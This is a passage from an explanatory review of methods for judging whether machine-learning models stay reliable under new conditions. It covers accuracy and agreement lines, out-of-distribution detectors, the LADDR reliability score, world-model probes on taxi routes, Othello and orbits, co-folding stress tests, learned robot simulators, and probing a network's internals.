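The line can even slope downwards, so the models with the best ordinary scores do worst in new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using more than 400 networks that classified satellite images. In the training data, the region of the world was correlated with the object in the image, and they also corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among the networks that had learned to reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The line sloped upwards as usual when the labels were clean, and less clearly upwards when the labels were noisy but the networks had not fitted all of them.

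A network has to memorise incidental details of an example to reproduce a wrong label, which can leave it with small weights on many irrelevant features. Suppose a classifier has one useful feature, which adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and 200 irrelevant ones, each with a weight of 0.01. In familiar conditions, the irrelevant features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. They mostly cancel out, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 0.14 and almost never outweighs the useful feature. But if new conditions shift each of them by one unit against the right answer, together they subtract 2 from its score, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

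If the new conditions moved the irrelevant features in random directions, the effects would largely cancel, as in Miller and colleagues' explanation. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem requires the shift to be at least partly aligned against the model's weights. They consider some alignment likely in practice, and the more irrelevant features a model uses, the less alignment is needed to reduce its accuracy. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't solve the problem. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

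Corrupting half the labels is extreme, and the image experiments also needed a spurious correlation. Still, a developer can easily check for two of the warning signs by having experts relabel a sample of the training data and by testing whether the model reproduces all of its training labels.

### Do the lines hold for foundation models?

Most of these models learned a single task from a single collection. A foundation model first learns from a broad mixture of data, and developers then adapt it through further training (fine-tuning) or by giving it instructions. Miller and colleagues had already found that broad early training could change the pattern. Fine-tuned networks stayed on the usual line for satellite images but formed a different line for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

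Agreement is harder to use with copies fine-tuned from one foundation model, because they start with the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. The copies still agreed too often when the fine-tuning data was shuffled or when each copy was given a different subset of it. The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the copies' final layers, which turn internal features into an answer, started from different random values. For CLIP, a model trained on images and their descriptions, the estimates of accuracy on corrupted photographs were off by about 15% with random final layers and 37% with shuffled data.

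People who only prompt a chatbot cannot randomise its final layer, but they could compare models from different developers. In the same study, models fine-tuned from several language models showed matching lines. But those were models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, and newer ones may resemble each other more. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond a baseline on a task where human readers were the standard. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement with the readers also rose, so some of the convergence may be shared improvement, and the task did not test accuracy under shift. The increase is still a reason not to assume that the 2024 result applies to current models.

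Success on one shifted test may also be a poor predictor of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. They tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%.

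Boglioni and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over from one test to another by saving each model at many points during fine-tuning. They used each saved version's ordinary accuracy to predict its score on each shifted test, then measured how far the actual score differed from the prediction. If robustness were one general property, a version that scored higher than predicted on one test should tend to do so on the others. This held for some pairs of tests, but for others the relation was negative. The same pair could give opposite results for two models, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models, up to about 30 billion parameters.

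These experiments cover one language task and models far smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show whether current systems behave the same way. But broader training has not obviously stopped models from relying on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions with misleading cues, and the best scored 37.9%. Later models may well do better. A developer using either line with a 2026 model should probably treat it as a hypothesis to check with some labelled data.

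### Is the test really out of distribution?

A stress test is evidence about new conditions only if they are new to the model, and people often misjudge which ones are. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined more than 700 tests on materials with a chemistry or crystal symmetry missing from the training data. A test could, for example, hold back every material that contains a certain element. Even fairly simple models did well on most of the tests. When the researchers compared the materials by the features that describe them, they found that most tests used materials from regions the training data already covered well, so the models were interpolating. A compound with an unfamiliar element can still be very similar to compounds of related elements.

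The models did badly mainly on tests whose materials lay outside the regions covered by the training data. On those tests, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Averaging all 700 results would hide this and could lead a developer to believe that the models extrapolate well and that more data would help further.

A low score can also be misleading, because the new test may be harder. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on either. The networks still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of the drop that other models showed there. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the drop on shifted image collections to a larger share of confusing pictures.

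With language models, the test questions may have been in the training data. Suppose 30% of a test's questions were, and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. It scores 72%, and a reader can't tell from that score alone that its accuracy on new questions is 60%. The collections that Boglioni and colleagues used came out between 2015 and 2020, before either family of models. They tried two methods of detecting leaked questions and mostly got no clear result, although the models had apparently not memorised the collections outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them directly was still harder than the researchers had expected.

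It is also unclear what counts as the same conditions for a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the test distribution to include the prompts, the format, the scoring rule and the judge. By that definition, rewording the instructions or changing the grading turns a familiar question into a shifted test. A good result on familiar content in a new format doesn't show that the model can handle new content in a familiar format, or vice versa.

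### Measuring how far away a new case is

Another approach is to check each new case as it arrives. Chemists have long done this with models that predict a property such as toxicity from descriptors, which are numbers that describe a molecule. Under the OECD's 2004 principles for these models, developers should define an applicability domain, the range of molecules for which the predictions are meant to hold. The simplest domain is a box bounded by the lowest and highest values of each descriptor in the training set.

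Chemists also use a measure called leverage, which shows how far a molecule is from the centre of the training data relative to their spread. For one descriptor x and n training molecules with an average of x̄, it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

A common warning level is 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n is the number of training molecules. With one descriptor and 100 training molecules this is 0.06, so the check flags any molecule more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average.

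Leverage can miss a gap in the middle of the data. If half the training molecules are light and half are heavy, a molecule of medium weight gets the lowest possible leverage, even though no training molecule was like it. A check based on the nearest training examples avoids this problem.

### LADDR, step by step

Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, describe such a check for instruments in nuclear reactors. They call it LADDR, short for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. It works as follows:

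1. For each quantity, the developers choose an "extrapolation diameter", the width of the range that one training example can cover.
2. When a new case arrives, the program finds the nearest training example and calculates the distance D to it, scaled by these diameters.
3. The program converts the distance into a score, exp(−2D). The score is 1 at a training example and falls to 0.2 at the edge of the diameter.
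4. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the model's prediction. Otherwise it rejects the prediction and turns to a backup.

With a diameter of 0.36, the score reaches 0.2 at a distance of 0.18. If the threshold is 0.5, as it was in the trial, the system accepts predictions up to a distance of about 0.08. The score, which Chen and colleagues call "relative reliability", depends only on distance, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such predictions are correct.

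Wider diameters let more wrong predictions through, and narrower ones reject more right predictions. The developers choose the diameter based on which mistake would be worse.

Chen and colleagues tried LADDR on a simulated reactor in which one of two coolant pumps slows down. A neural network estimated the highest temperature in the fuel from the flow of coolant and its temperature, and an estimate counted as right if it was within 10°C. The researchers deliberately used a poor network so that LADDR would have mistakes to catch. In the training data, the pump slowed to no less than 52% of its normal speed. In the new scenario it slowed to 39% or less, and the results were as follows:

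| | Network right | Network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction accepted | 6,865 | 400 |
| Prediction rejected | 3,783 | 3,487 |

The network was right 73% of the time overall and 94% of the time when LADDR accepted its prediction, but slightly more than half of the rejected predictions were also right. Every simulated accident starts at normal speed and passes through familiar conditions first, so this test too was only partly out of distribution. That is probably why LADDR accepted half of all the predictions even though the scenario was new.

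### Near but wrong, far but right

The 3,783 correct predictions that LADDR rejected were far from the training data, and the 400 wrong ones that it accepted were near. Such cases are unavoidable because error doesn't depend only on distance. A model that has learned that braking distance grows with the square of speed can be right at twice the highest speed in its data, provided the brakes and tyres still behave the same way. In chemistry, a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its effect enormously, which is called an activity cliff, so a model can be badly wrong about a molecule almost identical to one in its training data.

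LADDR has some protection against errors near the training data because it also compares fuel temperatures. Nobody can normally measure this temperature in a running reactor, so the comparison would presumably use the network's own estimate. An estimate far from the temperatures in similar training cases then gets a low score. This catches some bad outputs, but it also penalises a correct output when the temperature really has changed abruptly. A distance check can't detect a change in something nobody recorded, a weakness that also limits the "safety layer" for unfamiliar patients.

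The number of training examples needed also rises steeply with the number of quantities. If each example covers a width of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, seven evenly spaced examples can cover one quantity. Covering every combination of three quantities takes at least 7³ = 343 examples, and ten quantities take about 280 million. Real data usually fill only a small part of such a space, so far fewer examples may be enough, but Chen and colleagues have tested LADDR with only three quantities.

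Developers can measure how closely distance and error are related in their own field. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) did this for programs that detect text written by AI. For each pair of language models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' writing apart, and used its error rate as a measure of how similar the writing was. They also measured how well a detector trained on one model's text worked on the other's. The correlation between similarity and detector performance was 0.755, so similarity accounted for about 57% of the variation in performance, which is enough for a rough ranking of new cases. For simulations, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, by Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, describes comparing a learned model's performance near the edges of its training range with its performance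 further inside. If the error already grows towards the edge, developers have little reason to trust the model beyond it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Distances between raw pixels or words mean little, so OOD detectors for images and text usually work with the model's outputs or its internal features. One simple detector flags an input when the model assigns a low probability to its most likely answer. Networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but not always. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, the difference between their scores is 2x, where x is the input, and every training example had x below 1. As x moves further from the training data, the network's confidence rises, from 88% at x = 1 to 99.995% at x = 5. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* notes that methods based on confidence often fail when the shift is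 large.

Other detectors measure distance in the model's internal features, which can hide the difference that matters. For example, a detector using the background model's features would not flag a cow on a beach as unusual. Making a model more accurate under mild shifts doesn't necessarily improve detection either. In the image experiments that CSET describes, adding slightly edited copies of the training pictures affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve detection of very different data.

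Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones, only about one alarm in six is correct.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in several broad settings no algorithm can learn a detector that is close to the best possible for every kind of unfamiliar input. They also identified narrower settings in which learning is possible. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input. Suppose a detector has to reject scans of diseases that were absent from the training data, and some scans are too blurred to show which disease the patient has. At one hospital, 90% of the blurred scans show familiar diseases, so the best detector accepts them, while at another, 90% show new diseases, so the best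 detector rejects them. The training data contain only familiar diseases and are the same for both hospitals, so any detector trained on them will be wrong about at least half of the blurred scans at one of the two.

Developers therefore have to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs a model will meet. They often do this implicitly when they choose a collection of strange inputs to test the detector. A detector that recognises photographs of furniture among chest X-rays may still fail to flag an X-ray of a disease that appears in neither collection.

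## Tests of whether a model has learned how its domain works

Stress tests and detectors of unfamiliar inputs both depend on a guess about how new conditions will differ from old ones. Some researchers instead test validity, which is whether a model's outputs follow the rules of its domain, since those rules may still hold when conditions change. A driver who knows the street map can get around an unforeseen road closure because the other streets haven't moved. The tester usually has to know the rules already, so most experiments use maps, games and simple physics.

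### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give driving directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or north-east. The training data did not include the map itself. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes and a larger one on 91 million random walks through the streets.

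The shortest-route network produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. Both networks' top choice for the next turn was legal almost every time. But legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned how its domain works. In a game where players drop discs to fill seven columns, each a thousand discs high, a program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

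Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. In their compression test, they used two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same onward routes are legal after both, so a network that has learned the map should accept the same ones. In their distinction test, they used routes that lead to different situations and checked whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal after one but not after the other. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's next turn with a random legal one.

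| | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression score (true map: 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (true map: 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| With a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| With a 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour. The shortest-route network completed 69%, so it apparently recovered from very few detours. After a detour, the turns so far no longer form the start of a shortest route, so they are unlike anything in the network's training data.

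The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise follow a route. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with turns changed at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. That map was much cleaner, so isolated random errors can't explain the disorder in the network's map. But a network that has the right map and sometimes loses track of its position could also produce such routes.

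### Lost on the right map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas concluded in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that this is what happens. Using methods described later, they found an accurate street map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. When they edited the network's record of the taxi's position, the network usually changed the next turn to suit the new position, so it uses the map.

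The failures came on long trips. The training walks typically began nine moves from their destination, while the test trips had a median distance of 32 moves. When the network had made many moves and was still far from its destination, its signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of test trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network had located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed. Those pairs failed because the routes and their continuations together formed long trips.

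They found no such map in the shortest-route network, where only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard, so the two networks failed for different reasons. A failed behavioural test shows that a model is unreliable in the tested conditions, but it doesn't identify the cause, which matters for repairing the model. Longer training trips might be enough to fix the random-walk network, whereas the shortest-route network probably needs a different kind of data. The cause matters less to a passenger, because a network that loses track of a correct map is not much better than one with a wrong map.

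### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests examine a network on the task it learned. Developers often adapt a foundation model to new tasks, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for evidence of a world model in how a network adapts. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning method must favour some rules, and a network that has learned the states of its domain should favour rules that depend on those states. The inductive bias probe measures this as follows:

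1. The tester specifies a world model as a function φ, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. The tester creates many small datasets. In each one, every state gets a random answer, 0 or 1, and all inputs in that state get the same answer.
3. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset D, which gives a predictor m_D.
4. All the copies make predictions for the same held-out inputs, and the tester compares these predictions in pairs.

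Two scores summarise the comparisons. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often the predictions match when two inputs share a state:

R-IB = E[ 1{m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)} | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ) ].

D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often they differ when the states differ:

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)} | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ) ].

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and over datasets.

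Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each input is a list of moves to the right (R) or left (L). The held-out inputs are R and RRL, which both end at position 2, and RR and RRRL, which both end at position 3. The table shows two networks' predictions for these four inputs, in that order. One network tracks the position. The other uses only the last move and fits its training answers as well as that move allows.

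| Answers for positions 2 and 3 | Position network | Last-move network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

Each of the four datasets has two same-state pairs, which makes eight comparisons. The position network's predictions match in all eight, so its R-IB is 1, and the last-move network's match in four, so its R-IB is 0.5. Each dataset also has four pairs with different states, which makes sixteen comparisons. The position network's predictions differ in eight of these, so its D-IB is 0.5, and the last-move network's differ in four, so its D-IB is 0.25.

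Even the position network gets only 0.5 for D-IB, because two states often receive the same answer by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A tester needs both scores, because a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues applied a version of the probe for numerical outputs to planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' next positions, using 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

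In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also tested the network on the force of gravity. By Newton's law, the force between the sun and a planet is G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method given the true state did well with the same amount of data. They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits, on five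 samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance.

The strange formulas show that the network's force predictions followed no single law. They aren't evidence that the network contains five strange laws, because the search returns some formula for any set of predictions, however erratic. The network may also have been able to do well on its training task without learning much about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet kept to an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric description of orbits was enough to predict its position.

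The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that a transformer learns Kepler's geometry when given long stretches of an orbit and a model based on forces when given short ones. A model that fails the orbit test therefore lacks a bias towards Newton's state, but it may still have learned another orderly model of the orbits. The difference would matter if a passing star pulled the planets off their ellipses, because only Newton's laws would still describe their motion.

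### Boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's. The same study trained five types of network on 20 million games. The networks' top choices were legal moves about 90% of the time, but the networks had only a weak bias towards the state of the board. The transformer's R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB was 0.62. A transformer trained on the same small datasets from random parameters, without first learning Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning the game made the transformer no more likely to treat identical boards alike and more likely to confuse different ones.

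The networks were especially likely to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often placed discs wrongly but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move required little more than knowing which moves were legal. In the counter example, positions 2 and 3 also allow the same moves, so a network with this bias could not tell them apart.

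These scores come from only 210 openings, all containing the same ten moves in different orders. The researchers chose them to stop networks from recognising a board merely by which moves had occurred. Results for other stages of the game could differ.

### Does fine-tuning change the subject?

The probe may measure how a model adapts to fine-tuning rather than what the original model learned. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and many rules usually fit a hundred examples, so a network that tracks the board correctly during play could still come to rely on an easier feature when fine-tuned. Researchers have read board states from the internal activity of Othello networks, so the information can be present even when a fine-tuned copy makes little use of it.

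Vafa and colleagues argue for testing how foundation models adapt, because people use these models as tools for new tasks and a test on one fixed task can't represent that use. They treat the foundation model as a learning method, so they want to measure how it behaves after receiving new data. They also found that networks with better probe scores did better when adapted to other questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs.

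Which argument is stronger depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its own patients should care about the probe's result. If it will use the model unchanged, a poor result is only indirect evidence, and a test with forced detours is more relevant. The earlier study by Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves. A network can apparently play dependably without applying its knowledge of the board to new tasks, although the two studies used different networks.

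A good probe score would justify some confidence that the model will adapt sensibly to tasks that depend on the specified state, but it would not show that any particular adapted copy is accurate.

### Breaking the physics on purpose

Chemists can run a simpler test that needs no fine-tuning. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that attach to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. AlphaFold3, one of the best known, put 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on a standard benchmark, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.

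Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the pockets so that the ligand should no longer bind. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and they replaced every one that touched the ligand, in three ways:

- **Removal:** they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away most of what held the ligand in place.
- **Packing:** they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket.
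- **Inversion:** they used amino acids with properties unlike the originals.

The researchers started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. After removal, all four models they tested still placed ATP in the pocket in much the same way. After packing, two models still placed it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a complex that was not. Three of the four models again placed the ligand in nearly the same position every time, and the fourth model's prediction was wrong even before the changes.

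Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were after each kind of alteration. The model's confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among predictions scoring above 80, 42% to 52% still had the ligand in its original position, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins.

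The researchers based the expected answers on chemical reasoning, not on laboratory tests of the altered proteins. Some ligands might still sit loosely in a pocket lined with glycine, but predictions with overlapping atoms are wrong regardless. The models did respond to some changes. As the researchers attached more methyl groups to a sugar, which weakens its binding to the protein, one model moved the sugar out of the pocket immediately and two did so gradually.

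These failures are a good reason not to use the models to judge whether a mutation in the pocket would stop a drug from binding, but they don't invalidate the benchmark results for ordinary complexes. Passing would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reacts when every amino acid in a pocket changes may still miss the effect of changing just one, which is more common in nature.

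### Models that have only watched experts

Experimental structures mostly show molecules that did bind, so co-folding models have few examples of ligands that don't. Models that predict the results of actions can have a similar gap. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target. In expert recordings, a robot that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on these recordings should learn what each action does, but it could fit most of them just as well by predicting that the robot gets closer to the block whatever the action. Held-out expert recordings can't show which the model has learned, for the same reason that ordinary photographs couldn't distinguish the shape model from the background model.

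The mathematics is short. Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let π(a|s) be the probability that an expert chooses that action there. A model that ignores the action can still fit the average over the expert's choices,

Σₐ T(s′|s, a) π(a|s).

If the expert always chooses the same action in a state, this average equals the effect of that action, so a model that ignores the action is just as accurate on expert data. Expert data doesn't test the effects of any other action in that state.

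The AnyGoal benchmark has eight new tasks based on four familiar ones. In Avoid-T, for example, the robot has to stay away from the block. Each position and each action is familiar from training, but many of the combinations are rare. Every model family that Nam and colleagues tested had trouble with some of these tasks. To find out whether poor vision was the cause, they gave some models the true positions of everything instead of pictures. These models still planned well when the robot only had to move through free space, but when it had to handle objects, planning got worse and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. A step to the left has much the same effect everywhere in free space, so a model can reuse what it has learned, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where the robot touches the block.

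Nam and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Predictions changed less in regions where experts nearly always did the same thing. A developer could run this check before deployment to find places where a model may be ignoring the action. A small change isn't always a mistake, since some actions make little difference, and a prediction can change a lot and still be wrong.

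In the taxi experiment, training on random walks produced a better map than training on shortest routes. Similarly, the Othello network trained on artificial games coped with forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Developers who can choose their data should probably include some aimless behaviour, even if the model will only serve experts.

### Exploring first, then facing a change

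An agent can also gather its own data. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes WorldTest, a procedure in which an agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward and may restart it at any time. The agent then gets a task in an altered version of that environment. The researchers built 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. The tasks are to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules change, and plan a series of actions that produces a given arrangement.

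The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading AI models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and revised their beliefs. Newer models may do better. The result also doesn't show what any model would do outside grid worlds.

WorldTest scores only what the agent does in the altered environment, so the same test works for people and for any kind of program. But the score combines exploring, learning and acting. An agent that fails may have understood the rules but planned badly, or may never have tried the action that would have revealed them. A pass is more informative, because an agent can't easily pass by memorising rewarded behaviour. It is still evidence only about the kinds of question in the test. For example, an agent that notices when a rule changes may be unable to work out the new rule.

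### Learned simulators as test grounds

Some developers want to use world models to test other models. A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions, and testing one on real hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. When a world model replaces the hardware, the policy chooses an action based on an image, the world model generates video of the result, and the policy responds to the new image. This simulation is useful if policies that succeed more often in it also succeed more often on real robots. Ma and colleagues measure the correlation between the two success rates across policies.

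Researchers used entries from a public competition to find out what makes a simulator reliable. Reviewers compared simulated episodes with real ones and scored each from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 required the right outcome. The episodes contained 324,000 short segments in total, at about 20 to 30 per episode, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

Some automatic measures of video quality were misleading. Simulators with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower scores from reviewers (correlation −0.45). A simulator that produces a still picture has a perfectly steady background but ignores everything the robot does. Other measures of visual quality correlated strongly with the reviewers' scores. This seems to conflict with *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), which argues that realistic video is a poor sign of correct dynamics. But part of the correlation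 came from the scoring rule, which gave an episode with the right outcome a 3 instead of a 2 only if the video also looked good.

Long episodes are harder to simulate than short ones because each generated picture becomes part of the input for the next. Several simulators began well, but over the course of 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted or objects changed into something else. A test of single predictions would not have revealed these errors.

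Agreement with real trials is the best evidence for a simulator, but it applies only to the policies compared. Suppose three cautious policies succeed on 20%, 50% and 80% of real trials, and on 25%, 55% and 85% of trials in a simulator that never lets an object slip from the gripper. The correlation is perfect, but a faster policy might succeed on 90% of simulated trials and only 40% of real ones, because it swings objects hard enough to lose them. The faster policy takes the simulator into conditions that the cautious ones never reached, as Avoid-T does to a model trained on Push-T. Repeatedly improving a policy inside the simulator makes this more likely, because the process rewards any action that exploits the simulator's mistakes.

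The real trials in the GigaWorld-1 benchmark used one family of policies on eight tasks, and the company that built the simulator ran the study. The results are a reason to try the simulator on similar policies, but a different policy needs its own real trials first. A hundred trials would give a rough estimate of its success rate. If the simulator gave a similar rate, developers could use it with more confidence to compare small variations on that policy.

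### When nobody knows the rules

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works only if someone can specify a world model to test for. Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a disease develops or how an economy responds to a tax, but testers can often use partial knowledge.

Testers may know that two inputs describe the same thing, such as one molecule written in two notations or one patient's symptoms listed in two different orders. If a model's predictions for the two differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Testers may also know which way an effect should go, as Masters and colleagues did, without being able to calculate its size.

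For medicine, Chen and Zhu suggest checking predictions against known limits, such as the range of blood pressure a person can survive and the way drug levels change in the body. These limits have to be right. Chen and Zhu give a tumour shrinking without treatment as an example of an impossible prediction, but doctors have documented rare cases, so a strict rule against it would reject some correct forecasts.

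A tester can also compare several guesses about the structure a model uses. Vafa and colleagues did this when they checked whether the Othello networks sorted boards by their legal moves. The comparison can show which guess fits best, but the true structure may not be among the guesses tested.

If a model violates a well-established constraint, that is strong evidence against using it where the constraint matters, but meeting the constraint is much weaker evidence in its favour. A model that predicted a blood pressure of 120 for every patient would be consistent and stay within survivable limits, so testers also need to check that a model's predictions change when something important changes.

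## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Researchers can also examine what happens inside a network, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they found a street map in the random-walk taxi network. They were explaining failures that had already happened. For a model without a track record, it would be more useful to study its internals on familiar inputs and predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

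### Reading and editing a game board

A neural network processes each input through a series of layers, which produce lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the layers contain attention heads, which let one position in the input use information from other positions. A head gives each available position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but the network has no labels for what they mean.

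A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a transformer that had learned Othello only from lists of moves in 20 million random games. The transformer's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

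The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, was wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. Such a probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried it on a network with random parameters. It was wrong at least 25% of the time on that network, so training must have made the board much easier to read from the activations.

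A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. The linear probes did badly, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later described linear representations in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout, with very similar features.

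### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model's output may not depend on it. In the cows-and-camels example, the activations of the model that relies on shape might still record the colour of the ground. A probe could then detect sand perfectly, even though the colour had no effect on the model's answer.

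Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the model and observing the effect, which is called an intervention. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited boards. The network therefore uses its record of the board to choose moves.

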